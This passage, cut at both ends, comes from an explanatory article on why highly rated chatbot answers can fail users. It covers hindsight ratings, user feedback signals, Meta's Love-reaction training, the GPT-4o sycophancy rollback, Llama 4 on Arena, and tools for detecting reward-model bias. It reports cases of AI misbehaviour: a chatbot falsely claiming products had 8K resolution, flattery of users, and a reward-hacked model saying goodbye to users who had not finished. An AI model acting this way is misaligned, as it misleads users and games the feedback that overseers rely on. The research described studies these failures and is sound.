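- Buying one that does scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If a suitable television was available for $400 and the shopper paid $500, the score is 0.8.

A shopper who gives a rating straight after the conversation doesn't yet know this score. The rating depends on what they expect, and the chatbot influences what they expect:

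immediate rating: the value of the purchase, given what the shopper believes after the conversation

hindsight rating: the value of the purchase, given how it turns out

A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by helping the shopper choose well or by making a bad choice sound good. Only helping the shopper choose well raises a hindsight rating, which is given after the rater sees the consequences. Since waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, Liang and colleagues use a language model to simulate them, then show the rater the result. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the chatbot can't improve the simulated result by exaggerating, as long as the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims into account.

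The researchers trained small Llama models on either immediate or hindsight ratings, using a larger Llama model to simulate the shoppers and raters. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and in the same example the chatbot told the shopper that none of the products met the requirement.

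They then tested the trained chatbots with 200 people. Each person received a requirement for a product, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
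| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

The ratings are self-reported, but the researchers measured utility and regret from what people did. Before the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one led many of them to make bad purchases. A developer who looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

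Participants who initially rated the honest chatbot higher tended to have made better purchases, while initial ratings of the other chatbot had no significant relationship with utility. The participants came from the same pool and answered the same question, so the difference came from the chatbots. A rating that tracks benefit when developers collect it can therefore stop tracking benefit once they train a model to raise that rating.

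The experiment was designed to make deception easy. Shoppers had no other source of information, whereas a real customer could look up the specifications or read reviews. They were also assigned their requirements, so they had less at stake than people buying for themselves. And those who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they couldn't mark a chatbot down for talking them out of a good purchase.

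Simulating the outcome is also much easier for a television purchase than for a career decision. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages. For a student who receives worked solutions, for example, the simulation would have to predict what the student will remember in the exam.

### How far the results apply

All these experiments had to use tasks whose results researchers could record quickly. Mozannar and colleagues point out that real programming work can take months, but their participants had 35 minutes. Much of what people ask AI for, such as help with a wedding speech, has no agreed measure of success. We therefore can't tell from these results how often preferred answers fail to help in everyday use.

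The experiments also mostly compared two reasonable answers. People do recognise plainly bad ones. Balepur and colleagues included clearly wrong plans to check that participants were paying attention, and excluded only seven people for failing this or a similar check. In the mnemonic study, two of 47 students failed a similar check. Ratings can therefore steer a model away from bad answers even if they are close to useless for choosing between two decent ones. But developers often take both answers in a pair from the same model, so as the model improves, more of their comparisons are likely to be between two decent answers.

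Users may also want things other than speed and accuracy. A person might choose a slower plan because it is more interesting, or a coding assistant because it interrupts less. This is a good reason not to dismiss programmers' low ratings of CodeLlama-34b. It applies less to Planorama, where participants predicted which plan would make them faster and more accurate, and the 12 who did best received a $50 bonus. They were trying to predict their own success rather than expressing a taste for some other quality, and they mostly couldn't do it.

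Outcomes alone can also be a poor target, since a bizarre or offensive mnemonic may be easy to remember. The mnemonic researchers therefore combined students' ratings, their direct comparisons and the number of attempts they needed to estimate one effectiveness score for each mnemonic. They used these scores to choose which mnemonic in each pair to train the model towards. This also let them use pairs that had tied in the direct comparisons.

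## What feedback from product users shows

Developers can replace hired raters with users, who know why they asked and can often try the answer out. But users can still like answers that don't help them. Most users also don't leave feedback, a problem that paid rating largely avoids.

Developers therefore combine several signals:

| Signal | What developers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
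| Thumbs | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer | The few who respond may be unusually pleased or annoyed |
| Emoji reaction | A heart or other symbol added to a message | People may be responding to warmth, not help |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers the user picks | The question interrupts users, who may pick quickly to move on |
| Edit | How much of a draft the user keeps | People also edit good drafts, often in another program |
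| Repeated question | Whether the user asks again in other words | Users who give up don't ask again |
| Return visit | Whether the user comes back | People also return out of habit or loneliness |
| Inferred satisfaction | A language model's estimate from the conversation | Users often don't type what they think |

### Who leaves feedback

*Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Among those who had used the thumbs buttons, only 5.8% said they did so every time they used ChatGPT, and the most common answer was "sometimes" (34.8%). Reactions to individual messages are much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI assistant gave a heart (a "Love reaction") to about one message in 1,000.

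With so few responses, a change in who responds can look like a change in quality. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of 100,000 answers. If they press thumbs-up on 1% of the answers that satisfy them and thumbs-down on 3% of the rest, there will be 900 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, so 75% of the ratings are positive. If the developer then gives the model a warmer tone, and this raises the thumbs-up rate from 1% to 1.5% without satisfying any more users, the positive share rises to 82%.

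The mix of conversations that users rate can also shift as models improve. *Who's in Charge?* found that, among Claude conversations that users had rated, the share with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One possible explanation in the paper is that users complain less about basic mistakes as models make fewer of them, so emotional or personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback.

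Frequent users probably supply more of the feedback, because they see more answers. In *Mind the Style* (2026), frequent chatbot users were less likely to succeed at the task but more satisfied with the conversation. A friendly style was also associated with higher satisfaction after controlling for task success.

A better interface can get users to give more feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compared ChatGPT with FeedbackGPT, a chatbot with added tools for evaluating answers and refining requests. Participants gave significantly more feedback with FeedbackGPT, and their feedback was more precise and more closely tied to their goals. But it took more effort, and they rated their productivity about the same with both chatbots (3.65 against 3.63).

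Side-by-side choices avoid some of these problems because the same person compares two answers to the same prompt, and even a cheerful user has to pick one instead of giving hearts to both. However, users still choose before they have acted on either answer.

### Reading satisfaction from the conversation

Developers can also look for signs of satisfaction in what users type next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. They counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing. By this definition, more than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, and praise was rare.

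Many of these messages may not be complaints. A request to label the y-axis of a chart counts as negative feedback, but the user may be happy with the rest of the chart. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted users' messages differently and found that 57.0% extended or built on the earlier task, while only 2.9% retried or revised it. The two studies used different conversations, but their different definitions probably explain much of the contrast.

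Praise can be misleading too. In conversations from Arena, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that led to positive feedback were attempts to get around the model's safety rules. The users praised the model to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward the answers to these prompts.

Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 35.9% of the messages that the researchers had marked as feedback, and 61.1% of its flags were correct. Training a model on the content of complaints improved its answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

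Another of their tests shows how much a rater can miss by seeing only the original prompt. A reward model compared a chatbot's first answer with the one it gave after the user complained. The model rated the later answer higher 58% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it didn't. The later answer sometimes covers only the change the user asked for, which makes it look incomplete on its own. But a contractor who sees only the first prompt has the same difficulty, because users often use the complaint to explain what they wanted.

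Users often don't complain when an answer dissatisfies them. Jin and colleagues had 1,058 people chat with one of 20 models about their own tasks and write private notes on the answers. Most reactions (72.2%) were approving. The notes contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, but the messages from the same conversations revealed only 450. One person preparing for a conference abroad privately found a travel checklist generic, but just asked for a structured breakdown in their next message.

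GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to infer the private reactions users had recorded from the conversations, including the user's next message if there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap with the user's note and 3 means partial overlap. Asking people to record their thoughts may have made them more critical, so the notes could overstate how dissatisfied users normally are. The notes still show that a polite follow-up isn't good evidence that the last answer was what the user wanted.

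Companies nevertheless use inferred satisfaction on a large scale. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations that automatically estimated how satisfied users were. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study's methods, human annotators barely agreed on the quality of interactions in a validation set of 149 conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.13. The estimates may be more reliable for comparing averages across many conversations than for judging whether a particular user was satisfied. In a passage quoted by National Review, the study reports that both the classifier and users who gave direct feedback rated conversations higher when people asked for information or advice.

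### Whether people come back

Retention, the share of users who return after a given time, includes people who never press a feedback button and allows time for users to find out whether an answer worked. But people also return or leave for many reasons unrelated to any one answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimated developers' sentiment from their prompts to a coding assistant and found a weak correlation of 0.15 with whether they later returned, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation.

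Companies can measure a new model's effect on retention more directly with an A/B test, in which they give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week test of a conversational product with about 6,700 users in each group. The new version raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned within a week by 2.60 points. Total time in conversation didn't change, but sessions were 19% shorter, so a company that judged the new version by session length would have rejected it.

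*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained a chatbot on signals such as whether users replied and how long they kept talking. Annotators preferred some of the resulting answers to the original chatbot's by up to 12 points. But the signals based on length tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because provoking people can get them to reply again. Combining length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

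Long conversations are sometimes a sign of trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats in which people had developed delusional beliefs. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. The researchers didn't show that such messages caused people to stay, but a company that looked only at length would count these conversations among its most successful.

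### Training on Love reactions

Meta tested what happens when a model learns from users' reactions. Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active again 8 to 14 days later. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of answers given a Love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

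The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart (a Love reaction). Hearts are rare, so they raised the share of examples with one from about 0.1% to 10%. The model was very good at predicting which versions of the assistant would get more hearts. Across ten earlier versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

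Next, they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave the Love reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3:

| | No Love reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

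The Love-trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about the same length. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the Love reward.

People often give a heart when a conversation ends well, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the aggressive version began saying goodbye to users who hadn't finished, even doing so repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. This is reward hacking that began with a real pattern in users' behaviour.

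The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset these low scores. Safety scores still fell in both Love-trained versions. The paper's introduction describes a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't fit the aggressive version's results.

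The gains are also small in absolute terms. A 28% increase takes hearts from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,280, a rise of 0.028 percentage points. If the link between hearts and retention were causal, an increase of that size would raise the odds of a user returning by only about 0.02%. The link may not be causal, because someone who enjoys chatting with an AI may both give hearts and come back.

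The moderate version's gain is much less certain than the aggressive version's. Meta assigned users to versions at random but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt came from a different person, which gave an interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true interval is wider and could include zero.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer training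 data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points higher:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Combined reward for flattery |
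|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | −0.06 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.02 |

Both signals still score flattery as they did before, but a modest shift in their weights turns the overall penalty for flattery into a reward. With the KL penalty coefficient β at 0.1, optimal training would nearly halve the odds of a flattering answer under the original weights and raise them by 22% under the new ones.

Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

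In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that, according to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Retention was therefore not a useful check on hasty ratings here, because it favoured the same sycophantic model. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that the model went too far in validating users and keeping them talking.

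OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and complaints began immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the late-March version the company restored.

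It isn't clear why users liked the update in testing but complained after its release. Flattery may be pleasant at first and tiresome later. OpenAI's initial explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), fits this account. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the people who complained online were self-selected, and most users may have continued to like the model. In that case, the update failed because it was bad for users even though most of them liked it.

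OpenAI still considers thumbs data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is reasonable, because people are good at recognising plainly bad answers. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good.

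*Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence that a broader reward signal can limit behavior that users' ratings encourage. Claude users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. The researchers then wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers with this potential, sampled 32 answers to each, and selected among them with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Stronger selection barely changed the share of these answers, so the reward model neither reproduced nor corrected the preference in the thumbs data.

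Commercial pressure makes it hard for AI companies to disregard user approval. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, although Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Their attachment had clearly lasted, but that doesn't settle whether the model was good for them.

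### Llama 4 and Arena's voters

Companies can also tune a model to suit the people who vote on a public site. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered a different version, labelled "experimental", on Arena. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version.

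Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In these, the model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). AI News reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

The dispute was mainly about disclosure. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also changed its policies. Meta said that it tests many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't explicitly ban customised models and that Meta had labelled the model correctly. However, readers weren't told that the result didn't apply to the model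 they could download.

The experimental version's ranking accurately reflected the preferences of Arena's voters. The two versions' results show how far tuning can move a model up the leaderboard, though Meta hasn't published exactly what it changed. The results don't show which version was more useful. Arena's voters write their own prompts, but many visit to test models rather than to get something done. Liu and colleagues found more edge cases and poorly defined tasks in Arena conversations than in WildChat, a collection of chats from people using a free GPT service.

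*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private models that Meta tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Arena allowed some companies to test models privately and publish only the results they chose. Publishing only the highest score inflates it, even if nobody tunes a model to voters' tastes. If a company tests 27 equally good models, and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

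Access to Arena's data gives companies another advantage. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They conclude that companies may be overfitting to Arena instead of improving their models in general, though the gain could also reflect some general improvement. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

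### What companies have not published

OpenAI hasn't said how many people took part in the GPT-4o test, how strongly they preferred the update, or how much weight the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. It also hasn't published how the same people rated the model after several days of use, which would help show whether they tired of the flattery or kept enjoying it.

A main reason Meta chose hearts was their link to retention. Meta reports how its Love-trained models changed the rate of hearts, but not whether they changed retention.

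OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also haven't published how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings, so outsiders can't correct for differences in who responds. A company could estimate these rates by asking a random sample of users for a rating, including those who never leave one unprompted. It could ask the same people a week later whether the answer had helped. Companies may have run such tests privately, but the published results mostly compare one form of approval with another.

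## How the mismatch is detected

Highly rated answers can fail users when the reward model's scores don't match raters' preferences, when raters and users want different things, or when the answer people choose in the moment isn't the one that benefits them. A developer needs a different comparison to detect each mismatch.

| Gap | What to compare | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and reward model | Their judgements of the same answers | Regression on surface features, counterfactual pairs, bias benchmarks, automated searches |
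| Raters and users | Their choices between the same answers | Regression on surface features, automated searches |
| Immediate choice and benefit | What people choose and how they fare after using it | Follow-up of outcomes |

Most published methods deal with reward models or LLM judges, probably because researchers can query a model thousands of times for a few dollars. Asking people takes longer, and waiting to see what happens to them afterward takes even longer.

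### Adjusting a ranking for style

The cheapest method reanalyzes existing votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons and usually writes longer answers than its rivals. A regression can estimate how much of the model's lead is associated with length, then predict how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Their formula adds up three influences on the log-odds of winning, the scale on which Bradley–Terry scores are measured:

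log-odds = model term + φ · tanh(difference in length / s) + prompt term

The model term is the advantage of one model over the other, and the prompt term allows for some prompts being harder for the baseline. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is how strongly the judge responds to length. The tanh function levels off, so another 200 words make little difference once an answer is much longer than its rival. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and convert what remains into a win rate.

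A win rate of 60% corresponds to log-odds of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the regression attributes 0.325 of this to length, the remaining 0.080 corresponds to an adjusted win rate of 52%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length correction by telling models to be either brief or detailed. Before the correction, the baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the ranking by human voters on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena didn't adjust its votes for length at the time, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured length more than those voters did. With only 38 models in the comparison, though, the improvement could be chance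 (p = 0.07).

Arena adopted a similar method, called style control, in August 2024, the date on the copy published by LMSYS (2024). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the formula:

log-odds that A beats B = β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each model has a strength β. The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each γ is the weight voters appear to give the corresponding difference. For length, the researchers divide the difference by the two answers' combined length, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

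Length mattered much more than the other three features. With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, also controlled for emojis and how positive an answer sounded. Its coefficients were 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headings. Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking, as did the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that had caused the dispute over Arena's rules.

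### Why the adjustment can go too far

These regressions attribute the effects of anything correlated with length to length itself. In the example above, suppose the longer answers also contained more useful facts, and these facts accounted for two-thirds of the 0.325 attributed to length. Only the remaining 0.108 should then be subtracted, which would give an adjusted win rate of 57%. The reported 52% would penalise the model for being informative.

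Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Arena similarly warns that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

The adjustment can also be too small. Arena's formula uses a single length coefficient for all models, which averages over contests where the extra words helped and those where they were padding. It therefore lowers the score too much for a model whose long answers are informative and too little for one that pads.

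A developer could also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's answers and about the same length. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for mostly useless answers. The length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the formula treated the losses as an effect of shortness and predicted that full-length answers would have won. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

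Arena still uses regression controls, and some of the newer ones are easier to justify. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that users voting on these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression behind its text, vision, search and document rankings. Being on the left doesn't make an answer more useful, so removing that advantage discards nothing useful. The case for removing the company advantage is less clear, because a model from the same company may continue a conversation more smoothly.

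Style-controlled text rankings are also still available. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a public dataset of these rankings lacked a recent Gemini model, and a maintainer added it by hand. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, Markdown and loading time. Adjusting for loading time makes sense for judging the text but not for choosing a product, since a user may have good reason to prefer a faster assistant.

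### Comparing two sets of preferences

A style-controlled ranking describes the preferences of only one group of raters. To find a gap between two groups, such as contractors and users, a developer has to fit the same regression to each group's choices and compare the coefficients. If contractors favor length twice as strongly as users do on the same answers, the mismatch comes from who is rating.

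Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, made a comparison of this kind between people and language models. They used 13 factors, including length, formality, fluency and the share of incorrect facts, and gave each one a score:

factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T)

A factor's score is the number of pairs in which the preferred answer has more of the factor, minus the number in which it has less, divided by the total number of pairs, including ties. If people prefer the longer answer in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 30, with 10 ties, length scores 0.3. The researchers then ranked the factors for people and for each model and measured how well the rankings matched.

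When the models judged answers, their priorities were often close to people's, with a correlation of up to 0.822. The correlation never exceeded 0.289 when the models wrote the answers themselves. To measure this, the researchers asked each model for answers that would deserve scores from 1 to 5 and treated the higher-scoring ones as those it preferred. For summaries, GPT-4o's factor score for length was 0.978, meaning that the summaries it wrote to deserve higher scores were almost always longer. Those summaries also used more words that weren't in the source, which people slightly disliked. People cared most about whether a summary matched the source in intent and formality.

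A developer who tested only the model's judgement would have missed most of this mismatch. But asking for a "level 3" answer is artificial, and a model may vary length just because that is an easy way to make five answers different.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Counterfactual pairs avoid some of the problems of regression because they change the feature directly. But a language model asked to change one feature usually changes others too. It may correct spelling, smooth out the grammar or drop a detail, and the reward model may be responding to those changes.

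Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every answer twice. The first rewrite reverses the feature, and the second restores it. They then ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

effect of the feature = average of r(rewrite with the feature) − r(rewrite without it)

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both have its corrected spelling and smoother grammar, and these side effects cancel out.

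To test the method, they needed a feature that should have no effect on the reward. They chose whether a film review began with a vowel, then added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrected the typos even though its instructions were to change nothing else. For one review, the scores were:

| Version | Begins with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
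| First rewrite: "Great to see some…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate and a simple comparison of average rewards both moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60.

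When Reber and colleagues applied the double-rewrite method to leading reward models, they found a much smaller effect of length than simple averages suggested. NCSOFT had designed one of these models to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that the newer model improved less than it first appeared to, and that it may have started penalising complex answers.

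Reber and colleagues go too far in concluding that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of poor measurement. The rewriter's side changes cancel out only if it makes the same ones in both directions and they affect the reward independently of the feature. Length can break the first condition, because a rewriter may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. If it adds only padding, the estimate measures the reward model's response to padding, which may be quite different from its response to the longer answers that a policy learns to write. The researchers also say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a policy trained with that model.

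Averages over all answers can also hide a difference between adding a feature and removing it. Removing the numbered list from a recipe may lower its reward a lot, while adding one to a condolence letter may not raise its reward at all. The researchers therefore report separate estimates for answers that originally had the feature and those that didn't.

A double rewrite shows what a reward model responds to, but not whether people respond the same way. To find out, a developer has to show people the same two rewrites, much as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did with single rewrites. Imperfect rewriting matters less in that comparison. If the rewriter also fixed some typos, both people and the reward model saw the corrected text, so a difference in their choices is still a real disagreement, even if the developer is wrong about which feature caused it.

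### Benchmarks that set style against quality

A bias benchmark, such as RM-Bench or JudgeBiasBench, is a fixed set of answers for which researchers already know which is better. In the most useful items, the worse answer has an attractive style, so a model that relies on style will get them wrong.

Suppose a reward model picks the correct answer 95% of the time when that answer also has the nicer layout, 80% when the layouts match, and 45% when the wrong answer has the nicer layout. Its average accuracy is 73%, which looks respectable. The 50-point drop between the easiest and hardest pairs shows how much it depends on layout. (These numbers are invented.)

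He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, report results for three public reward models on JudgeBiasBench and a similar test, RewardHackBench:

| Reward model | JudgeBiasBench | RewardHackBench overall | Surface features | Sycophancy | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6% | 70.2% | 81.8% | 68.6% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral | 69.0% | 70.2% | 81.3% | 77.6% | 47.4% |
| Skywork-V2 (1.7B) | 75.8% | 76.9% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 69.0% |

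The last three columns are categories within RewardHackBench. FsfairX and RM-Mistral have the same overall score, but RM-Mistral is nine points better on sycophancy and six points worse on off-topic answers, so the overall score would be of little help to a developer choosing between them. All three did worst on off-topic answers, a weakness that testing only for length or lists would have missed.

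A benchmark's correct answers are fixed in advance, so it doesn't show where a reward model's failure came from. The model may have learned a preference its raters had, or exaggerated one. Asking raters to judge the same items would settle which. If they make the same mistakes, the developer needs better ratings, and if they don't, the fault is in the reward model.

A benchmark can also contain shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for them in RewardBench2, a widely used test of reward models. In the part that tests whether an answer stays focused, greater length and heavier formatting were strongly associated with the rejected answers. A reward model could therefore do well on that part by giving long, heavily formatted answers low scores, without assessing focus at all.

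### Finding biases that nobody specified

The methods above test for biases that someone has already thought of, and few people would have thought to test for goblins. Several newer methods use language models to propose candidate biases, much as WIMHF does with its learned features, and then test them.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for biases in the ratings themselves. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Their method starts with the judgements and works back to the principles:

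1. A language model sees pairs of answers with the rater's choice and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the data, saying which answer it favours or that it isn't relevant.
5. The program keeps the principles that most often match the raters' choices.

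To search for biases, the researchers tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs from Arena and PRISM, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on the full datasets. The figures show how often each principle matched the raters' choices, among the pairs where it was relevant:

| Principle: choose the answer that… | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| is too long | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| has a numbered list | 62.3% | 71.6% |
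| takes a definite stance without nuance | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| stresses neutrality over information | 40.8% | 58.0% |
| is general and vague | 26.8% | 26.1% |

Raters in both datasets strongly disliked vagueness. Arena voters also tended to reject neutrality, while PRISM raters, whose conversations covered more contentious subjects, tended to favour it.

The figures for excessive length may not measure excess. The language model marked that principle as relevant to about 97% of pairs, but it is unlikely that nearly every pair contained an answer that was too long. The model probably just picked out the longer answer, in which case the figures show only the familiar mild preference for length.

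Findeis and colleagues also used the method to compare groups of people. PRISM participants from one region had rated the model Mistral-7B unusually highly, and the principles suggested that they liked its brevity. Another group's principles often described a preference for more detail. Such a comparison could reveal a gap between contractors and users, but the two groups supplied only 30 and 80 pairs, and the researchers tested the principles on the same pairs that had produced them. They also stress that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several lists of principles may fit equally well.

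### From a pattern in the data to a bias in the model

UNMASK makes its candidate features more precise by having a language model write each one as a short yes-or-no test in code, such as whether an answer has more than five list items. The code applies the same test to every example. The method splits the data in two and keeps only the features that predict the labels in both halves, which removes many coincidences.

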